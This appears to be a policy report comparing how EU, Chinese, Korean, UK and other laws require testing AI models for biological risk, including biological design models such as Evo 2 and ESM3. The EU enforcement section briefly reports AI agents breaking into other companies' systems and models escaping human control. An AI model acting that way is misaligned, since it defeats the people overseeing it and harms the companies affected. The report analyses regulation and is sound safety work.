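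Before it appoints experts, the Commission must check their ties to the industry, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to evaluate models for biological risk have worked for the companies that make them, so this check may leave few candidates.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The implementing regulation partly supports this claim. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest. But it must first find an apparent breach of the Act on initial examination. This is an emergency power, and most models will reach the market without officials testing them.

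### Does the Act reach a model still in the laboratory?

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the rules therefore do not apply to a model still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

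This dispute began with AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, but it also matters for biological testing. According to the official, the Commission would not step in merely because a company was developing a dangerous model in its laboratory and had skipped a biological evaluation, but it could act once the company released the model. The duty to test before release would then depend mainly on the threat of enforcement after release.

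Article 55 supports the opposite argument, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Code follows this broader approach and calls for signatories to run lighter tests throughout development. A court would have to decide how far the exclusion limits Article 55's coverage of development.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but not if they pose systemic risk. A company that used a new frontier model in its Paris office might therefore have to evaluate it before it had any customers. It is much less clear whether the company would have to do so if only its staff in California used the model.

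### The enforcement record

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and divides the requests into two groups. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

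In October the inquiry became more specific. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control. On 6 November the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

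ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act when she discussed these requests with journalists. That fairly describes what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to by signing the Code, but it overstates what the Act requires of companies that did not sign. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying who must do it, and the preamble accepts internal testing as well as independent external testing. If the Commission treats outside evaluation as the only adequate method, non-signatories will probably challenge it.

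The questions officials have described publicly concern escaped agents, security and monitoring. The request about outside evaluators would also cover biological tests, but the Commission has not published the answers. It had announced no fines under these provisions by late November, so nobody outside the Commission knows what it would accept as an adequate biological evaluation.

The Commission is trying to depend less on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue in an open letter that this capacity is badly needed. They complain that the most demanding duties depend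 on providers' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They call for officials to verify claims such as evaluation results, and to follow their questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act's largest omission is that it does not require approval before release. A provider must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply.

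There is no common pass mark either. One company might consider a model too dangerous once it gives novices a measurable advantage in the laboratory, while another might accept that advantage if its filters block most harmful requests. Both approaches could fit the Code if the companies justified them, so the AI Office has to judge each company's reasoning separately.

Outsiders will see little of that reasoning. Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Unlike the regulator in California, the AI Office can read the full text.

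Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Some of these models are still in use, and those with open weights will remain in circulation whatever their providers do by then. The Act does not cover a model that its provider keeps off the EU market entirely, although a pathogen designed with that model could still reach Europe.

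### Models A and C

Model A used 30 times the European threshold for training compute, so its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks. If the provider has signed the Code, it must specifically address biological risk, normally bring in an outside evaluator, and give the AI Office a report by the day of release or soon after. If the provider has not signed, it must persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate. A provider with $2 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $60 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

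Model C shows the difference between Europe and the United States most clearly. Its developer could publish the weights in California, New York and Illinois without saying anything about biological risk. In Europe, the model exceeds the threshold fivefold, and neither the provider's modest revenue nor the open weights make a difference. The Act excuses some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. The maximum fine would be €15 million, a far larger share of this company's revenue than $60 million is of its bigger competitor's.

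Open weights should also make the evaluation harder to pass. A signatory has to test for what likely attackers could do, and anyone who downloads Model C can remove its refusals or train it further on virology papers. Testing only the finished version with its refusals intact would not meet that standard. The provider also could not easily claim that Model C was "similarly safe" to a closed competitor, because users of the closed model cannot alter it.

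The timing of enforcement matters more for Model C than for Model A. If the AI Office found a serious problem three weeks after release, it could order Model A's provider to switch off access in Europe. A similar order to Model C's provider would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

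## What do the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and other countries require?

None of these countries has a law that expressly requires a developer to test a model for biological risk. China has the strictest procedure. Companies there test public chatbots against a detailed standard and file the results with the state, but the standard deals mainly with political content, discrimination and data. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess risks, but doesn't specify biological ones. The United Kingdom has an experienced government testing body, but no law requires companies to give it their models.

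### China's assessment and filing

China's main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Most general chatbots open to the public fit that description.

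In practice, the provider tests its own model, writes a report and submits it to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials may test the model with their own questions before they accept the filing. Article 17 refers to older rules on algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after a service starts, but the regulator expects generative AI companies to finish the process before launch.

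The Measures call this a filing, not a licence. However, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not completed it, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. Under the Measures, officials can also order a provider to suspend its service and can block a foreign service that does not comply. For a public chatbot, the procedure therefore works much like the fifth level of duty, approval before release.

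The Measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months, or sell it only abroad, without filing anything. The institute behind Model B, the DNA model, would probably not have to file even if it put the model online for everyone. The model's sequences might count as "other content", but the institute would probably be exempt because they can hardly sway public opinion.

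### What the Chinese test measures

The filing rests on a technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
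- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy (7)
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine (2)

Under the standard's reference method, the provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. People and software each check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and in each check at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The provider also tests refusals with at least 300 questions that the model should decline, and the model must decline 95% of them. It must also answer at least 95% of another set, which includes harmless questions about Chinese history and culture, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

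The standard does not mention biological weapons, either among the 31 risks or elsewhere. Its predecessor was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The general provisions of that document told providers to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons", but this warning disappeared when the requirements became a national standard. Even the 2024 document had the same 31 risks and no biological test, so a provider could pass every numerical check without asking its model about a pathogen.

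A careful provider could still include some biology questions in the test. Instructions for making a weapon might count as endangering national security, or as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But the 90% pass mark would make such questions nearly useless. If 50 of the 1,000 questions that people check were about dangerous pathogens, a model could give harmful answers to all 50, acceptable answers to the rest, and still pass with 95%. A tolerance of 10% may be reasonable for insults or factual errors, but a single harmful answer about a pathogen could be enough for an attacker.

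The standard applies to the model's direct output, before any later processing, so a separate filter does not improve the score. Training the model to refuse does improve it, so a model with an expert's knowledge of virology could pass by refusing to share that knowledge.

Under the 2024 document, providers could assess themselves or hire a third party. A provider that assessed itself needed signatures from its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment. The regulator could check the result.

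The standard is less legally binding than its wording suggests. Its number begins with GB/T, which means it is recommended. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains that such standards often become obligations in practice, and a company that ignored this one would have trouble filing. CSET, which published an English translation, finds it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

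Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, concludes in *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national standards on AI security concentrate on current harms, not emerging risks from frontier models. A requirement to test for biological risk does not appear imminent either. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the priorities that TC260 published in April 2026, which include agents, humanlike chatbots, guardrails and data protection, but not biology. The work on guardrails might still touch on biology.

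### China's governance framework and Biosecurity Law

Chinese officials have expressed concern about biological misuse mostly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, covers the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and sets out a way to grade AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The framework warns that extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve documents and use them in their answers.

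Among other countermeasures, the framework proposes excluding sensitive data on biological and other weapons from training, the Carnegie Endowment reports. This suits open-weight models because users cannot simply switch it off. But a developer would still need a biological evaluation to check whether the exclusion had worked, since a model can piece together dangerous advice from ordinary virology papers. The framework is guidance, so developers can ignore this recommendation without breaking any rule.

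TC260 has since issued version 3.0, and in September 2026 China's AI regulator drew attention to risks where AI meets biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Neither step created a duty to test. In October the newsletter also covered experts' drafts of an AI law, which have no legal force. The legislature had already dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 agenda. It did add a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

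China's new rules on ethics review could bring in some outside scrutiny earlier, while a project is still under way. High-risk AI projects need an additional round of expert review. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final regulation allows an authorised outside centre to conduct either the initial review or the additional one, but not both for the same project. Reviewers could ask the developer of a DNA model for biological tests, but whether they do may depend on supporting standards that two government-linked institutes plan to write.

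China's Biosecurity Law has been legally binding since 15 April 2021. It covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, bioterrorism and biological weapons. It prohibits developing or acquiring biological weapons and classifies biotechnology research and development by risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or file a record.

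The law does not mention AI models, but it defines biotechnology research broadly, as work that uses science and engineering to understand, alter, synthesise or use living things. A regulator could argue that this covers training Model B, which proposes new DNA sequences, in which case a Chinese institute might need approval before it started. The definition fits a general chatbot such as Model A much less well. Even for Model B, the institute would have to get permission for the research, not test the finished model.

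### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted the 2024 summit where developers made voluntary safety commitments, and has since passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires the companies responsible for the largest AI systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life cycle, and to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

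The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the act, sets the size threshold. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, says that systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP count as "high-performance AI", a figure taken from the ministry's notice of the draft decree. The ministry then announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The threshold is the same as in the American state laws and ten times the European one.

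Article 32 does not name biological weapons or any other specific danger. One can argue, as with Article 55 of the EU AI Act, that a duty to assess a frontier model's risks includes biological ones, but the argument is weaker here because the preamble and code that support it in Europe do not apply. The Korean ministry has published guidelines on advanced AI safety, but they cannot add a duty that the Korean act does not contain.

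South Korea's rules are best read as imposing the second level of duty, testing by the developer's own method, for risk in general. Even this reading may overstate the duty, since the ministry might accept a written analysis as an assessment.

A separate part of the act, Articles 33 to 35, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in critical sectors such as health care. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis by the Stimson Center think tank, notes that one system can fall under both parts. According to Cooley, high-impact operators must make efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights before they build the AI into a product. This assessment covers how a system treats the people it is used on, but not whether someone could use it to make a virus.

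South Korea's enforcement is light. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* says companies can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. Skipping a risk assessment is not on that list, so the ministry could fine a developer only if it refused an order to carry one out. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* likewise says that officials put corrective orders before penalties.

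Even these fines are mostly on hold, because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, investigations are generally deferred too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. This exception comes too late for biological risk, because testing before release is meant to prevent those deaths. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duty itself, so it still applies.

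Model A exceeds the South Korean threshold, so its developer would have to assess the model's risks if it offered the model in South Korea. Models B and C fall below the threshold, so their developers could publish the weights there without an assessment under Article 32.

### The United Kingdom's institute without a statute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it the power to demand a model, see a company's test results or delay a release, so, like CAISI in the United States, it depends on developers' consent.

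Many developers have given that consent, and the institute has published more about biology than most government testers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that leading models had become better than biologists with doctorates at advising on failed laboratory experiments. It also reported that novices with access to a model were several times more likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus (producing live virus from its genetic material) than those with only the internet. This second result measures uplift directly, but only in writing a plan, not in doing the laboratory work.

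The institute also tests safeguards. Its specialists took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. Companies can evidently make their safeguards much stronger, and an outside tester can measure the difference. But a developer with weak safeguards is free to decline the test, and the public may never learn that it did.

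In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK's Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, said more cautiously that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". More than two years later there was no such law, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

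A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee has members from both Houses and several parties, but it cannot make the government legislate. A bill based on its human rights proposal could include biological testing, since an epidemic threatens the right to life, but it could equally focus on discrimination and privacy and leave the institute's work voluntary.

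The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop, produce or acquire a biological agent except for peaceful purposes. Like the American ban, it does not require AI developers to test their models.

### Six other countries

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is binding law, but businesses need only try to cooperate with government policy, and the act contains no penalties. The government may investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Releasing a model in Japan without a biological evaluation would not violate the act.

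Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which left a voluntary code for generative AI. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws instead of a new AI statute. Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and a new safety institute instead. Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but the bill has no legal force unless it is enacted.

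Singapore has influential guidance but no statute that requires testing of frontier models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers in detail how to evaluate AI systems and build secure places to do so. This research agenda could help a future legislature write a test, but developers are free to disregard it.

### Does the Biological Weapons Convention fill the gap?

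Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975. Article I bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" such activity on its territory. The British act of 1974 and the American ban in 18 U.S.C. 175 put the Convention into domestic law.

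The case for an obligation to regulate AI models rests on the word "prevent", because a government that only punishes people after an attack has not prevented it. The parties have agreed at their review conferences that the Convention covers all relevant scientific and technological developments, including those made since the 1970s. If a government's own testers find that a model helps novices recover viruses and the government does nothing, it is harder to argue that the government has taken every necessary measure.

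But the Convention leaves each party to decide which measures are necessary, and it bans weapons and agents rather than knowledge. Article X also commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, which most biological models serve. No inspectorate checks compliance. Lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties apply it, and the parties have not generally treated Article IV as requiring them to test AI models. Proposals at the Convention's meetings have been to encourage such testing and to consider future regulation, which suggests that the treaty does not already require it.

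The opponents have the better argument at present. The Convention probably requires governments to take the danger seriously, and that general duty may grow with the evidence, but it does not require them to choose pre-deployment testing over, for instance, compulsory DNA screening. The Convention also binds only states, so even if a government were in breach, the developer of Model A would not have to test it until that government passed a law requiring it.

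UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, has a similar limit. It requires all UN members to adopt effective laws to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring biological weapons, and to control related materials. These include technology that could be used to design such weapons, if a treaty or a national control list covers it. A country could list certain biological AI models and require a licence to export them, but the resolution does not require it to do so.

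### Countries against the five levels

The table shows what each country's law requires for AI testing in general. None of these laws explicitly requires testing for biological risk.

| Country | 1. Publish a testing policy | 2. Test by own method | 3. Test to a set standard | 4. Be tested by an outsider | 5. Obtain approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Security assessment of public services | Yes in practice, for content and data | Optional, though officials may test | Filing works much like approval for public chatbots |
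| South Korea | No | Risk assessment above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | Only by agreement | No |
| Japan | No | No; duty to make an effort to cooperate | No | No | No |
| Canada, India, Australia, Singapore | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brazil | No; bill only | No; bill only | No | No | No |

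## Which models escape the rules that exist?

Biological AI models, which work directly with DNA and proteins, are the largest omission. No major jurisdiction clearly requires their developers to test them for biological risk, mainly because the models are too small or too specialised to fall under existing laws. General-purpose models below the size thresholds also escape, as do many models that are altered after release, used only for research or kept inside a company.

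### Evo 2 and ESM3

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with partners including Stanford University and the chip company NVIDIA. The model was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life, and can process up to a million letters at once. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two main uses. Evo 2 can estimate how natural a sequence looks, which helps researchers predict whether a mutation will damage a gene. It can also write new sequences as long as a small bacterial genome or a yeast chromosome.

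Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, so anyone can run or retrain the model. People downloaded it more than 88,000 times in the first year from the code-sharing site GitHub alone, according to Arc's *Evo 2*.

The developers chose to take an important precaution by excluding from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. They then tested Evo 2 and found that it was bad at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and that its scores were unrelated to how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. No law required this biological evaluation, and it covered only the model as Arc released it.

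ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, handles a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and function together, so a user can supply part of this information and have the model fill in the rest. Chan and colleagues report that it designed a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. Anyone can download ESM3-open, the smallest of the model's three sizes, while EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger ones through its own servers.

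For the open version, the company removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. These precautions help, but Chan and colleagues describe later studies in which researchers partly recovered abilities that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3 had tried to leave out.

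The clearest evidence of what these models can do is that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those genomes produced working viruses in the laboratory. Arc hopes that later designs will help treat bacterial infections. The genome the researchers started from has only 11 genes, and another group found that Evo 2's working designs stayed close to known phages. A phage cannot infect a person, and a dangerous human virus would also need to spread between people and get past their immune systems. But the models that designed these working viruses used at most about a fifth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

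### Training compute against the legal thresholds

ESM3's makers have published its training compute. Evo 2's can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, which assumes six operations per parameter per token. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA, which gives about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. The table also includes ESMC, another protein model in the ESM family, with a figure from its model card, *ESMC 6B*.

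| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 (size part of the EU's general-purpose test)? | Share of 10^25 (EU systemic risk) | Share of 10^26 (US states, South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2×10^24 (estimate) | Yes | 22% | 2.2% |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07×10^24 | Yes | 11% | 1.1% |
| Model B (invented) | 10^24 | Yes | 10% | 1% |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2.37×10^23 | Yes | 2.4% | 0.24% |
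| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 10^23 (estimate) | Borderline | 1% | 0.1% |
| ESM3-open, 1.4 billion parameters | Probably about 10^22 or less (estimate) | No | 0.1% or less | 0.01% or less |

None of these models comes near a threshold that triggers a duty to assess risk. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have covered most of them because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences.

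Growth in training compute might bring biological models under the existing laws, but the largest known runs were still around 10^24 operations in Epoch AI's survey *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the training compute of the largest protein and DNA language models had been growing about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a wide margin of error. At that pace, a successor to Evo 2, which came out in February 2025, would have passed 10^25 in the spring of 2026 and would pass 10^26 around the start of 2028. Epoch AI also concludes in the survey that progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. If so, a biological model could become considerably more dangerous without getting any closer to a legal threshold.

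### Why the EU's guidance seems to exclude them

In Europe, a model's output matters as well as its size, because the duty to evaluate applies only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's working test, set out in guidelines of July 2025, a general-purpose model must be trained with at least 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A draft had set the compute minimum at 10^22 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

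The European Commission chose these kinds of output because they allow flexible content that suits many tasks, according to its *General FAQ*. The AI Act's preamble gives a similar reason, with text, audio, images and video as examples. Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 model pass the size part of the test, but they produce DNA and proteins rather than these kinds of output. One of the guidelines' own examples further weakens the case for counting them as general-purpose. A model built specifically to predict the weather is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP (Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* reproduces the example), which is about the compute used to train the largest ESM3.

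Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that this leaves a dangerous gap. She points out that the EU's code of practice covers models that could make a biological attack more devastating, as well as models that could make one easier. Biological models may be the most likely to make an attack more devastating, yet their developers can reasonably conclude from the guidelines that they have no duties.

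Hopkins suggests two ways to close the gap without changing the law. First, the Commission could accept that proteins and DNA are languages. The guidelines do not say that the language must be human, and ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot reads and writes words. NVIDIA's technical page for Evo 2, *evo2-40b*, gives the model's output type as "Text", but that label describes a file format. Counting proteins as a language looks strained because the Commission justifies its language test by saying that models trained to generate text or speech can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

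Hopkins's other suggestion is stronger. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the working test can still, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. Hopkins argues that ESM3 does this within biology, and that one biological model's output often serves as another's input, which widens what each can do. Arc Institute's own description of Evo 2 supports her argument. In *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, the institute's chief technology officer compares the model to the core of an operating system, on which others can build many applications.

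Neither suggestion would by itself require anyone to run a biological test. A general-purpose model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below the systemic-risk threshold, so EU law would require its provider to produce some documentation and a copyright policy. The duty to evaluate would apply only if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

### The case for designating ESM3

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission could and should bring ESM3 under the Act. They conclude that the model "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated", although the paper's title suggests that the Act already covers it.

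Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They then argue that ESM3 meets the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The definition requires that a model can be built into many other tools, which ESM3 plainly can. It also requires generality, and here they rely on the preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters. They concede that the preamble's examples weaken their case and that the Commission's guidelines make it hard for biological models to qualify.

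If the Commission nevertheless treated ESM3 as general-purpose, it could designate the model as posing systemic risk even though it falls below 10^25 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues stress that the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had biological risk in mind. They want the Commission to designate ESM3 and rewrite its guidelines. A slower remedy would be to amend the Act so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose.

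The paper is weakest on compute. It focuses on ESM3-open, because an attacker could most easily obtain that version, and gives its training compute as 1.07×10^24 FLOP. But the makers' own page, Biohub's *ESM3*, gives a figure of over 10^24 for the version with 98 billion parameters. ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters, and the training data came to 771 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above, ESM3-open would have had to go through all of that data about 165 times to use as much compute as the paper reports, and about 15 times to reach even 10^23. ESM3-open, which anyone can download, therefore probably fails the compute part of the Commission's test as well as the language part. The larger version passes the compute part, but its makers still control access to it.

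The claim that ESM3's danger justifies designating it under the Act also needs more support. The test under the Act is whether a model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but Qureshi and colleagues show only that ESM3 might help with parts of an attack. They acknowledge that they based their ratings on its documentation and their own judgement rather than on measurements. The Act's mention of biological sequences doesn't settle the question either, because it could also apply to a chatbot that had learned to read DNA.

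The paper makes a good case that the law is badly designed. The EU can treat a model as a systemic risk only if the model is general, but generality is weak evidence of whether a model could help cause an epidemic.

The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to Hopkins or to Qureshi and colleagues. In its FAQ, it leaves the question open, describing the guidelines as non-binding and promising to assess each case individually. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now, the developer of Model B could publish the model's weights in Europe without a biological evaluation and would have a good defence if anyone objected.

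### How many developers test anyway?

Developers could still test these models voluntarily, as Arc did, but few report doing so. For its survey, Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. It then used language models to pick out the relevant ones and extract the details. The resulting list has 1,196 models, most released since September 2024. Staff examined 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported safeguards.

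Of these models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment from before release, such as a consultation with biosecurity experts. Only 2.3% had an evaluation that tested whether the model could do something dangerous, and 3.2% had any safeguards. Frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 raise these figures, and they accounted for 68% of the models with evaluations. Without them, only about nine models out of well over a thousand had an evaluation, and 1.4% had safeguards.

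An earlier count suggests that little has changed. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* examined more than 360 biological models in 2025 and found safeguards in fewer than 3%, although the most capable models tended to have more.

These surveys measure what developers wrote down, and some developers may have tested a model without mentioning it. Epoch AI left out papers that it could get only by buying them individually, and it has little information about models that drug companies build for themselves. The hand-checking would have removed safeguards that the software wrongly reported, but would not have found those it missed.

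A low rate of testing is also less worrying if most models are harmless. About half the models on Epoch AI's list design proteins or small molecules, typically for medicine. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a more selective study, in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for potential misuse. They rated 13 as high concern and another 15 as needing a closer look. Just over half received neither rating. Some of the high-concern tools could predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

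Chan and colleagues found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. They report that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open-source.

### General-purpose models below the thresholds

Model C's developer has to evaluate it in Europe but not in the United States. A somewhat smaller chatbot, trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, is just below Europe's systemic-risk threshold, so its provider would not have to evaluate it there either unless the Commission designated it.

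Such a model might have little knowledge of virology, but it could operate a specialized virology tool. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) found that AI agents can already manage the first steps of using biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The paper recommends further tests of whether agents can complete design work. If someone connected the 9×10^24 chatbot to Model B, neither developer would have to test its own model or the combination.

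### Models altered after release

About a fifth of the biological AI models on Epoch AI's list are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, meaning that someone trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Fifty-eight of them build on the ESM-2 family of protein models.

The EU's guidelines treat a company that changes a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if nobody outside the original developer knows that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other models. The Commission wanted to spare the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and it expects few of them to exceed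 the limit.

Compute is the wrong measure for biological risk. The limit for Model C, a third of its original training compute, is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP. A company that downloaded Model C and trained it on virology papers with 1% of the original compute would use 5×10^23 FLOP, far below the limit, and could publish the result without becoming a provider. But the new model might be much better at virology than the one that Model C's developer tested.

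European law partly addresses this problem by requiring a developer that has signed the code of practice to consider, before releasing an open-weight model, what attackers could do to it. But the developer cannot foresee every data set that others might later train it on. In the American states, a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model would escape the main duties in any case, because its revenue would be too low.

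### Research and internal use

EU rules do not cover either development work before a model reaches the market or models made solely for scientific research. Hopkins considers the research exemption narrow and says it does not apply to the largest ESM3 model, which has commercial uses.

Model B is harder to classify. A non-profit institute developed it, presumably for scientists, but is also publishing the weights for anyone to download. If the licence allows commercial use, research is no longer the model's sole purpose. A research exemption would make little difference under the American state laws, because few academic institutes could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

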